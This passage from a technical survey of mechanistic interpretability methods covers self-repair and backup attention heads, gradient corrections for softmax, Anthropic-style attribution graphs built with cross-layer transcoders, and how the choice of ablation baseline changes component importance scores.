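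*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from larger models. It compares the outputs of whole layers in seven families of open models, over about 100,000 tokens. In five of them (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), a layer's output tends to partly oppose that of the layer just before it, with a cosine similarity that averages about −0.2 and goes as low as −0.4. When Patrawala and colleagues doubled a layer's contribution to the next layer's input, the next layer opposed it more strongly, so it does seem to respond to its input. Among the strongest directions in a layer's output, the next layer cancels some almost completely and strengthens others by about half.

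This is much weaker than the erasure of L0H2's output in GELU-4L. For two vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the later one removes a fifth of the earlier one, compared with about nine tenths for L0H2. Patrawala and colleagues did not compute logit scores either, so their results don't show how far direct logit attribution errs in these models. The effect is strongest in the first two thirds of the layers, so high scores there most need checking. GPT-2 and Phi did not show the pattern at all, so GPT-2 Small, the usual model for IOI studies, is a poor guide to this effect.

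### Backup components

Wang and colleagues found the backup heads in GPT-2 Small in 2022. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found a similar effect in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect. On 1,209 factual prompts, ablating a layer usually did less harm than its direct score implied. They had expected at least as much harm, because the ablation might also disrupt later layers. Instead, a later attention layer increased its contribution to the answer, and late MLP blocks that normally lower the top token's logit lowered it less. For middle layers, these two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit.

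Wang and colleagues suspected that the compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. But Chinchilla also compensates and was trained without dropout, so dropout is not a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that training might occasionally break components by accident. Part of the 70% compensation also comes from MLP blocks that normally cancel an attention layer's output and have less to cancel once that output is removed. An ablation alone cannot distinguish this from a backup component taking over.

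*Conditional Co-Ablation*, from July 2026, looks for the individual heads that take over when others are ablated. On its IOI prompts, GPT-2 Small's logit for the right name is 2.57 higher than for the wrong one, and ablating all three name movers lowers this difference only to 2.29. The same ablation raises the direct contribution of eight known backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

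The method ablates every candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the name movers, and ranks heads by how much their effect grows. Writing $z_M$ for the logits when the set $M$ is ablated, $S$ for the name movers and $\mathcal{E}$ for the size of a change in the logits, the score of head $u$ is

$$\mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S\cup\{u\}}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_\emptyset - z_{\{u\}}\big).$$

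A backup head has a small effect while the name movers are present and a larger one once they are removed. A head whose effect is about the same in both cases scores near zero, whether it is irrelevant or important.

This ranking's separation score of 0.941 is an AUC, where chance is 0.5. The best method that used only the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, reached 0.758. Removing three other heads instead did similar damage but gave a score of about 0.40, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

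*Conditional Co-Ablation* also proves that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as a head that does nothing, so no score built from those quantities in the intact model can distinguish the two. Direct logit attribution does very well when researchers apply it both before and after the removal. Ranking heads by how much their direct score changed gave an AUC of 0.971. That result is somewhat circular, since the IOI study had identified the backups in much the same way, but it suggests that the main weakness is looking at only one run.

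The method requires someone to name the primary heads first, and it works less well outside this circuit. Across four kinds of mechanism, the average rank correlation between its scores and the repair each head carried out was only 0.12.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) found redundancy in ten small transformers trained to sort numbers. Some components had large gradients but seemed unimportant, because ablating one reduced accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points. Ablating them together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the individual results predict, but this overstates the interaction because 14 is the ratio of the joint drop to the average individual drop, not to the sum of the individual drops.

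### Attention that compensates for itself

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that compensation can happen inside a single attention head, without a backup head. A head gives every earlier position a score, and a softmax turns the scores $a_j$ into weights $s_j$ that add up to 1. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values at those positions.

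In their example, the weights are $[0.5, 0.5, 0]$ and the values are $[1, 1, 0]$, so the output is 1. If an intervention suppresses the first score, the softmax moves its weight to the second position, which holds the same value, and the output is still 1. Suppressing only the second score also leaves the output at 1. Suppressing both moves all the weight to the third position, and the output falls to 0.

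Gradients miss this for the same reason. Let $g_k = \partial z/\partial s_k$ be the sensitivity of a logit $z$ to the $k$-th weight. Raising the score $a_j$ raises its own weight at the rate $s_j(1-s_j)$ and lowers every other weight $s_k$ at the rate $s_j s_k$. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j(1-s_j)\,g_j - \sum_{k\neq j} s_j s_k\, g_k = s_j\sum_{k\neq j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k),$$

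where the last step uses the fact that $1-s_j$ is the sum of the other weights. If two positions carry the same information, then $g_j = g_k$ and their term is zero. Positions with different information contribute almost nothing, because their weights $s_k$ are tiny. In the example, taking the head's output as $z$, the first weight has a gradient of 1 and the first score has a gradient of 0.

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so a more realistic version of the example has weights of $[0.49, 0.49, 0.02]$ and an output of 0.98. The gradient of the output with respect to the first score is $0.49 \times 0.02$, or about 0.01. Suppressing one score lowers the output by about 0.02, while suppressing both lowers it by 0.98. Components that help set these scores will therefore seem unimportant whether researchers use gradients or single ablations.

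Edin and colleagues change the gradient calculation in three ways, and leave the model's own output as it was:

- In the backward pass they recompute the softmax at a temperature of 2, which flattens the weights. In the realistic example the weights become roughly $[0.45, 0.45, 0.09]$, and the gradient more than doubles.
- They freeze the LayerNorm scale.
- They halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If $X = 3$ and the model computes $4X \times 5X = 180$, then gradient times input gives 360, because it credits $X$ in full for each factor.

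They tested the combination, called GIM, on a public benchmark for finding circuits, with four models from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1 8B. The main measure is how much of the model's task performance a circuit retains, averaged over circuit sizes. GIM averaged 2.13, compared with 1.56 for the best earlier gradient method, which uses integrated gradients, and 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching. Scores can exceed 1 because a circuit can outperform the full model by leaving out components that make the right answer less likely. On a second measure, which scores circuits on how closely they match the full model's performance, GIM and the integrated-gradients method did about equally well.

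The softmax correction's contribution to the gains is less clear. Edin and colleagues removed one correction at a time in a test that needs less compute because it scores input tokens instead of components. Using five models and six datasets, they measured how far the model's prediction fell after they deleted the highest-scoring tokens. A bigger fall means better scores. Removing the halving rule lowered this measure by an average of 0.30 across the 30 combinations of model and dataset, compared with 0.12 for the LayerNorm freeze and only 0.01 for the softmax correction.

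The freeze did not always help. For Qwen-2.5 3B, removing it improved the measure on five of the six datasets (from 0.63 to 0.81 on the hate-speech data, for example) and made no difference on the other. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B, removing it helped slightly on FEVER and hurt on the other five datasets. In a companion test, which keeps only the top tokens and checks whether the prediction stays the same, Qwen 3B did better with the freeze on five of the six datasets. Edin and colleagues do not explain the exceptions. Freezing the scale seems to be a good default, but researchers would have to test it on each new model.

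They did find the softmax effect in every input they examined, between 65 and 1,200 times per input on average, depending on the model and dataset. The count also depends on the thresholds they used to judge whether information was similar. They point out that a joint effect is the right thing to estimate only if the intervention would change several attention scores at once.

### Two marksmen

Edin and colleagues compare the attention case to an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither soldier caused the death if we judge each one by what would have happened without his shot.

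Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) sets out the usual sense of the term, in which the causes contribute to an effect but are not necessary for it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) distinguishes this from preemption, in which one cause keeps the other from acting, as if the second soldier fired only when the first did not. Backup heads are a case of preemption, and researchers can find them by removing the primary heads and repeating the search. When both causes act at once, removing one component at a time reveals neither, so researchers have no obvious place to start.

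Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. When several components have the same effect, their contributions usually add, so each still has some measurable effect of its own. The attention result comes close, but it concerns attention scores rather than whole components, and a small individual effect usually remains.

Removal is not the only possible test. One can also start from a run in which neither cause is present and add one of them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify the connections in a circuit by whether either input is enough (an OR gate), both are needed (an AND gate) or the inputs add up. They show that removing components one at a time cannot recover a complete OR gate, and that restoring them one at a time cannot recover a complete AND gate. For two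 components and an outcome that goes from 0 to 1, the effects of one component are:

| | Removing it when both are present | Adding it when neither is present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both are needed | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The two tests together distinguish all three cases. For two components, the Shapley value averages the two test results. The resulting scores add up to the outcome but are the same in every row, so someone who sees only 0.5 and 0.5 cannot tell whether disabling one component would change nothing, halve the outcome or reduce it to zero.

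With more components, there are more situations in which to measure each one. In *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026) tested all 1,024 combinations of ablated and intact heads for ten heads from the IOI circuit. One name mover, head 6 in layer 9, had an effect of 0.15 logits when they tested it alone, but its effect ranged from −1.21 to 0.19 logits depending on which of the other nine heads were ablated.

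## Attribution graphs that hold nonlinear parts fixed

Freezing the final normalisation scale is enough to split a logit among components, but it does not explain why each component wrote what it did. To trace a logit back to the words of the prompt, researchers have to follow contributions through the earlier layers. Three kinds of nonlinear step make this difficult: the normalisation before each block, the softmax that sets a head's attention weights, and the activation functions in the MLP blocks.

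If all of these nonlinear parts keep the values they had on one prompt, only additions and multiplications by fixed numbers remain. Every path from an input word to the output is then linear, and the paths' contributions add up exactly. The best-known method of this kind comes from the AI company Anthropic. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied it to a model after replacing the model's MLP blocks.

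### Replacing the MLP blocks

Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, which makes a graph of neurons hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues therefore trained a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLP blocks with features. Only a few features are active on any token, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) had already used transcoders that imitate one block at a time. In the cross-layer version, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

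$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'} .$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations and $\hat y^\ell$ approximates the MLP output $y^\ell$. JumpReLU sets a feature to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold. Training reduces the squared error of this approximation while penalising feature activity. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with 88 active per token on average and a normalised error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, with 235 active per token on average and a normalised error of about 21.7%.

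Small errors compound when the transcoder replaces the MLPs in every layer at once. For the research model, the resulting replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test was fairly hard because it excluded tokens that the original predicted with more than 80% confidence.

Ameisen and colleagues then correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. They run the original model and record its attention patterns, its normalisation denominators and the difference between each MLP output and the replacement model's approximation of it. They hold the patterns and denominators fixed and add the differences back as constants, which they call error nodes. The result, called a local replacement model, reproduces all of the original's activations and logits exactly on that prompt.

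The exact match is not evidence that the transcoder is any good. Even a transcoder that always output zero would give an exact match, because the error nodes would supply the MLP blocks' entire output.

### From edges to a readable graph

The nodes of an attribution graph are the active features, the token embeddings, the error nodes and the output logits. Leaving out token positions, the weight of the edge from a feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ to a feature $t$ in layer $\ell_t$ is

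$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell_s\le\ell<\ell_t} \big(W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s\to\ell}\big)^{\!\top} J_{\ell\to\ell_t}\, W_{enc,t} .$$

$J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the residual stream at a later layer with respect to the residual stream at an earlier one, with the attention patterns, denominators and MLP outputs held fixed. It is a sum over paths, where each path contributes a product of one matrix per layer, either the identity (for a residual connection) or an attention weight times a head's matrix. The formula carries what $s$ writes along every path and measures how far the result points in the direction that $t$ reads. Influence that runs through a third feature appears in the graph as a path of two or more edges.

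The edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold, not to its activation. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from one source and 2 from another. Its input of 5 exceeds the threshold, so its activation is 5. Removing the second source would lower the input to 3 and the activation to 0. The second source's edge weight of 2 is correct as a share of the input but understates how much removing that source would reduce the activation.

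Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node to sum to 1. With these values in a matrix $N$, the strength of all paths of every length is

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \cdots = (I-N)^{-1} - I .$$

Researchers prune the graph by keeping the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the logits, and then the edges responsible for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically removes nine tenths of the nodes. They then group similar features by hand into "supernodes", which are the boxes in the published diagrams.

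The graph is no longer exact after this step, because the remaining edges don't add up to each node's input. Taking absolute values also means that a component that contributes +2 and another that erases it by contributing −2 both count as influential, even though they cancel.

### How much the graphs account for

Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter, because it counts only influence that traces back to the prompt's tokens. In one example, the research model completes "Examiner interviews are available via" with "telephone", and the graph had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the scores were 0.78 and 0.37.

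Other groups can now build such graphs for open models, using libraries such as the one Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit-Tracer*. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents another open library and reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement scores of about 0.8 for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The higher scores aren't evidence that the method has improved, because the models and prompts were different.

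A high score doesn't guarantee a useful explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts". Their published cases come from that quarter, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Sometimes the errors hide the mechanism being studied. When a user asked in scrambled letters for malware and the model refused, almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace where the refusal came from.

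Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default, and features for well-known people suppress them. When someone asks about Michael Jordan, the model answers partly because the "can't answer" features are inactive, but a feature with zero activation has no edges in the graph. The researchers found the mechanism by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

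### Why a head attends where it does

When attention patterns are frozen, an attribution graph can show what a head moved between positions, but not why the head attended to one position rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph traces the answer to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show how the model found it. They call their graphs "essentially useless" for many cases like this.

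Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with the score that a head gives a position before the softmax. The score is linear in the residual stream at the position doing the attending and also in the stream at the position it attends to. If these two vectors are sums of parts $u_i$ and $v_j$, including a bias and an error term, then

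$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_i\sum_j u_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j ,$$

where $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key weights. Each term credits a pair of features, one at each position.

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features on "Sally" from the input to these heads' attention scores, Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and produced generic aunt names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads, but freezing the attention of all the others cut that number by more than half. They suspect that other heads otherwise compensate, much as backup heads do in the IOI task.

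The method can also show that a plausible guess is wrong. When Haiku was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads responded directly to a match between the fruit and the stated colour, and others to a mismatch. Haiku therefore did not seem to work out the colour first and then compare. Changing "yellow" features to "red" in the input to these heads' attention scores flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

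Explaining an attention score doesn't fully explain the attention weight, which also depends on the scores of all competing positions. Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to find the important competing positions. To identify which head carried each edge, they also replaced transcoders with features of the residual stream itself, so contributions through the MLP blocks are no longer linear.

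In related work on attention, Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, look for low-dimensional signals that cause heads to attend to particular tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) splits attention scores by feature and measures how much of each score remains unexplained.

### A graph made of the model's own parts

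Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *Every Component Is a Lookup*, build a linear graph without training anything new. They assume that the residual stream is additive, as in direct logit attribution. They also assume that attention heads and MLP blocks both compute $\phi(S)\,U$, where a function $\phi$ turns scores $S$ into weights on a list of values $U$. In a head, $\phi$ is the softmax and the values come from token positions. In an MLP block, $\phi$ is the activation function and each neuron's fixed output vector is a value.

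The UNPACK algorithm starts from direct logit attribution and passes the credit backwards. It divides a component's credit among the values according to what each one wrote, then divides each value's share among the earlier components that helped to select or form it. For attention, the query, key and value inputs each get a third of the credit. UNPACK therefore gives credit for where a head attended, which circuit tracing does not. UNPACK also needs no error nodes, but its units are heads and neurons, which are harder to label than features.

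The two assumptions leave two further choices open: the equal thirds, and a rule that keeps shares from becoming very large when positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Without that rule, the method's ranking of input tokens beat the reversed ranking on only 53% of 15 test prompts, which is about chance. With the rule, it did so on all 15 at every setting from 0.2 up. UNPACK also treats the LayerNorm scales as constants.

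In Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for how strongly components feed later blocks predicted the damage from cutting those connections. Rank correlations within layers averaged 0.72 to 0.96. This supports the connection scores but not the backward division of credit, which is not used to compute them.

The IOI task can be used to check how UNPACK divides credit, because Wang and colleagues had already established the circuit by intervention. They found, for example, that "S-Inhibition" heads steer the name movers away from the repeated name by changing their queries. Over 100 prompts, UNPACK ranked an S-Inhibition head first among the inputs to the name movers' queries, but only tenth among the inputs to their keys. It ranked all three tested connections near the top, as long as the ranking excluded layer 0 heads.

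Layer-0 heads received a lot of credit whether or not the prompt involved the task. Chen, Plaat and van Stein propose that these heads act like a bias term, a constant that contributes to every output. To distinguish such components from those that matter for the task, they compared the IOI prompts with matched control prompts in which no name repeats. Components of the known circuit in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the contributors 30 to 70 percentage points less often on the control prompts. Other components dropped by at most 19 points, and those in layer 0 hardly changed. Chen and colleagues therefore treat a large drop in credit on the control prompts as a sign that a component is causally important.

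This comparison works better for groups of heads than for single heads. Heads 1 and 10 in layer 0 kept their credit on the control prompts, yet both belong to the known circuit, where they detect repeated names. A head can receive similar credit on two prompts while writing different information. Among the inputs to the name movers, an S-Inhibition head (head 6 in layer 8) appeared 8.7 points less often on the control prompts, while a head outside the circuit (head 4 in layer 1) appeared 11.0 points less often. Their shares of credit fell by 59% and 32% respectively, which separated them better. The comparison also requires a suitable control prompt, which the paper did not have for its second task, completing a year with a later one.

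### Testing a graph against the original model

UNPACK keeps the original components, but a transcoder, which replaces a layer, can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism. In an informal note, *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) trained transcoders to imitate a layer that computes absolute values. When one data point made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder learned a feature just for that point, although the original layer treats it like any other. Penalising differences between the derivatives of the layer and the transcoder removed the extra feature in this small case.

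Cross-layer transcoders can also skip steps in a computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests them on a hand-built network that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR means exactly one of the two is true. The first layer computes the XORs and the second combines them. With enough pressure to keep features inactive, the transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly but used no second-layer features, because its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. The contributions in a graph of this transcoder would add up exactly, even though the graph would omit the second step.

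The training penalty encourages such shortcuts, because an active feature can write to additional layers with little increase in the penalty. The evidence from real language models is indirect. In graphs for Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions came from the first two layers when a cross-layer transcoder was used, but they were spread evenly over the layers when each layer had its own transcoder. Some of the concentration in early layers may be intended, since cross-layer transcoders are meant to merge features that repeat from layer to layer.

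*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that two models can produce matching outputs but work differently. Researchers therefore have to intervene in the original model. Ameisen and colleagues do this by changing a feature's activation, fixing the resulting MLP outputs over a range of layers, and then running the original model's later layers. Within that range, the direct effects in the graph are guaranteed to appear, so confirming them does not test the graph. Effects in later layers can fail to appear, and Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

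One prompt asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph shows a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin", and another directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Suppressing the Texas features in Haiku and activating California features from a similar prompt about Oakland changed the model's answer to "Sacramento". If the Texas features had been a by-product, the swap should not have changed the answer in this way.

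Other results are harder to explain. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6 in 36 + 59, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 to itself in the ones column. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

These experiments test the direction of an effect better than its size. Ameisen and colleagues often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero did too little, and they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. In a more systematic test on 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graphs. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect.

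When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original model, the effects were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged further with each layer. The effects differed more in size than in direction, and they suspect that the frozen normalisation denominators caused this. Attention was frozen in both models, so the comparison could not detect errors caused by freezing it.

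An exact sum therefore gives one way to account for the original model's output, given the attention patterns, scales and errors of a single run. It does not show that the model computes its output that way, or what the model would do if something changed. The most informative test would be to predict how much the original model's output will change, then measure the change without holding attention and normalisation fixed. Leaving them unfixed matters because, in the "Aunt Sally" experiment, far fewer heads seemed to be needed to carry the answer when the other heads were frozen. Unusual inputs would make the test harder, since mechanisms that agree on ordinary text may produce different outputs on them.

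## What a component is compared with: the choice of baseline

How much the output changes when a component changes depends on what the component changes to. Researchers call that replacement value the baseline, and every contribution is a difference from some baseline. For direct logit attribution the baseline is zero, even though no baseline appears in its formula.

The choice of baseline can decide whether a component has any effect. Suppose that $a$ in the two-vector example is $(3,0)$ on every input. Its effect against a baseline of zero, with a live scale, is still −0.2. But its average output is also $(3,0)$, so its effect against that average is 0. Both figures are correct, because $a$ lengthens the stream but its output carries no information about which input the model received.

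### Five kinds of ablation

To get figures for $b$ as well, suppose it is $(0,4)$ on half of the inputs and $(0,-4)$ on the other half, so the logit is either 0.8 or −0.8. The table gives the effects on an input where the logit is 0.8. The last row measures harm by the squared error in the logit.

| Ablation | Replacement for the component's output | Question | Effect of $a$ | Effect of $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
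| Zero | The zero vector | What if the component wrote nothing? | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| Mean | Its average over a set of inputs | What if it wrote the usual thing? | 0 | 0.8 |
| Resample | Its output on a random input | What if it responded to some other input? | 0 | 0 or 1.6 |
| Counterfactual | Its output on a chosen, closely matched input | What depends on the difference between these two inputs? | 0 | 1.6 |
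| Optimal | The constant that does the least harm on the task | How well could the model do without this component's information? | 0 | 0.8 |

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), which looks at attention heads that emerge when developers train models to reason, splits a head's output into its average over a reference set and its deviation from that average. Zero ablation removes both parts, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) used both kinds of ablation to cut GPT-2 Small down to the parts that one task needs. In that setting, zero ablation amounts to deleting a component, and mean ablation to replacing it with a constant vector. Zero is the right baseline for someone who intends to delete the component.

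The choice of baseline sometimes hardly matters. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five heads in Llama-3.1-8B and measured accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a gap smaller than the spread between random samples of the problems. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), a model learned from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the relevant heads returned it to ordinary addition on every test item, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to the item. Both experiments removed a group of heads that the task depended on heavily, and both counted correct answers. They don't show that different baselines would produce the same ranking of 144 heads with mostly small effects.

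*Thinking Sparks!* reports a case where zero and mean ablation agreed less closely. In pilot experiments, the practical versions of mean ablation barely distinguished one group of heads from another, so the study used zero ablation, which it describes as a test of sensitivity to removal and not as the only correct method. It is fair to want a stronger test for this reason, but some of the extra damage from zero ablation may come from removing constants that the rest of the model relies on.

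Even "set the head to zero" is ambiguous in code. An easy mistake is to zero part of the attention block's final output, after the output matrix has already mixed all the heads. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compared this with zeroing the head before the mixing. On a copying task, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common.

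### Why zero is not a neutral baseline

Whether a head's output is zero depends partly on which of the model's parameters happen to store a constant, so zero is a less natural way to represent the head's absence than it looks.

In GPT-2, each head adds a fixed vector $b_V$, its value bias, to the value $v_j$ that it reads from every position $j$. The attention weights $s_j$ add up to 1, so with the head's output matrix $W_O$,

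$$\sum_j s_j\,(v_j + b_V)\,W_O = \sum_j s_j\,v_j\,W_O + b_V W_O .$$

The last term is the same on every input, wherever the head attends. The attention block also has an output bias $b_O$, which belongs to no particular head, and one can move all the heads' constants into it:

$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_h b_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)} .$$

The widely used library TransformerLens does this by default when it loads a model, according to its *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* page. The model still computes the same function, but each head's direct score falls by $w\cdot(b_V W_O)/S$, and the bias term's score rises to compensate. The effect of zero-ablating a head also changes, because the ablation no longer removes the constant. If $a$ were a head whose whole output was its value bias, its effect would change from −0.2 to 0. Two researchers could therefore report different scores for the same GPT-2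 head if only one of them turned off the library's processing when loading the model.

The other four ablations give the same results before and after the move, because the replacement value shifts along with the head's output. This is a good argument against zero ablation, at least for claims about what a head does with its input. More generally, Elhage and colleagues point out that one can always rewrite a model without biases by folding them into the weights and adding a dimension that always equals one.

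The example applies less directly to newer models, because developers now commonly leave out the attention biases that GPT-2 has (Thomas, 2026, *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32d*). But TransformerLens adds value biases to models that have none, such as GPT-Neo, to hold what it folds in from LayerNorm's bias, according to its *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* page. A head can also write a constant without any bias. Heads often attend to the first position, and if every prompt starts with the same token, a head that attends only there writes the same vector every time.

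Zero is a meaningful baseline for a model trained with dropout, because the model has learned to treat a zero as a missing signal. But Li and Janson point out that dropout also encourages redundancy, which makes any single component's effect harder to find.

### Deletion and spoofing

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, start from the best performance a model could achieve on a task without a given component. Replacing a component's output can hurt performance in two ways, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the input that later components need. Spoofing inserts wrong information, which either makes the model treat the input as a different one or conflicts with the other components' outputs and produces a state that never occurred in training.

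A model might rely entirely on one component to tell two possible inputs apart. If the component's information is removed, the model should give each answer a probability of one half, for a loss of $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which reflects the missing information. If the component instead supplies its value from the other input, the model gives the wrong answer a probability of one, and the loss is infinite because the component has supplied false information.

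To measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible, Li and Janson look for the constant that does the least harm. Let $M(x)$ be the model's normal output on input $x$, and $M(x,a)$ its output when the component always writes $a$. The loss $L$ measures how far the second is from the first (they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions). The optimal constant is

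$$a^* = \arg\min_a\, g(a), \qquad g(a) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[L\big(M(x,a),\,M(x)\big)\big].$$

No ablation that removes all of the component's information about the input can have a lower expected loss than $g(a^*)$, the minimum of $g$. Such an ablation must draw its replacement $A$ independently of $x$, so its expected loss is $\mathbb{E}_A[g(A)]$, an average of values of $g$, which can't be lower than the minimum. This applies to zero, mean and resample ablation, but not to counterfactual ablation, where the matched prompt depends on the original one and may still carry useful information about it.

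There is no formula for $a^*$, so Li and Janson start from the component's mean and improve it by gradient descent. The mean is the best constant if later computation is linear in the component's output and the loss is squared error, but it can be a poor choice otherwise. Suppose a component writes +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, and the next layer uses only the square of this value. The mean is 0, so mean ablation changes the square from 1 to 0 and does damage. Replacing the output with +1 on every input would do no harm, because the square would still be 1.

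Li and Janson compared the methods on all 156 attention heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, using the IOI task. "Counterfactual" here means a prompt with the same wording but different, randomly chosen names, and "counterfactual mean" is the average over such prompts.

| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal loss as a share of this method's (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
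|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Counterfactual mean | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, optimal ablation causes about a ninth of the loss from zero ablation and a third of the loss from mean ablation. Li and Janson attribute the rest of each loss to spoofing, since a harmless constant contains no more information about the input than a harmful one. This makes "spoofing" a very broad term. Zeroing $a$ in the two-vector example deletes no information, so its whole effect would count as spoofing, even though a slightly larger logit hardly gives false information about the input.

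The rank correlations show how much the order of components depends on the baseline. Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best earlier method when a suitable pair of prompts exists, and they take its rank correlation of 0.907 with optimal ablation as a sign that optimal ablation measures something similar without needing pairs. But the two methods agree less on average loss than on the median component. The average optimal loss is only 12% of the average counterfactual loss, against 88.9% for the median component. The gap must come mainly from components with large counterfactual losses, which a circuit study is most likely to discuss.

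### Whether "best achievable performance" is the right question

Optimal ablation is a good test of whether a task needs the information in a component. If some constant works as well as the component's real output, the task doesn't need that information. But researchers often have other questions, and the wrong values that Li and Janson try to avoid are useful evidence for some of them.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, replaced a component's output at the last position with its output on a similar prompt, and separately with zero. With $Y$ the logit difference between the correct answer and a wrong one, and $Y'$ the same difference after the replacement, they scored each intervention by

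$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-Y')^2\big]}{2\,\mathrm{Var}(Y)} .$$

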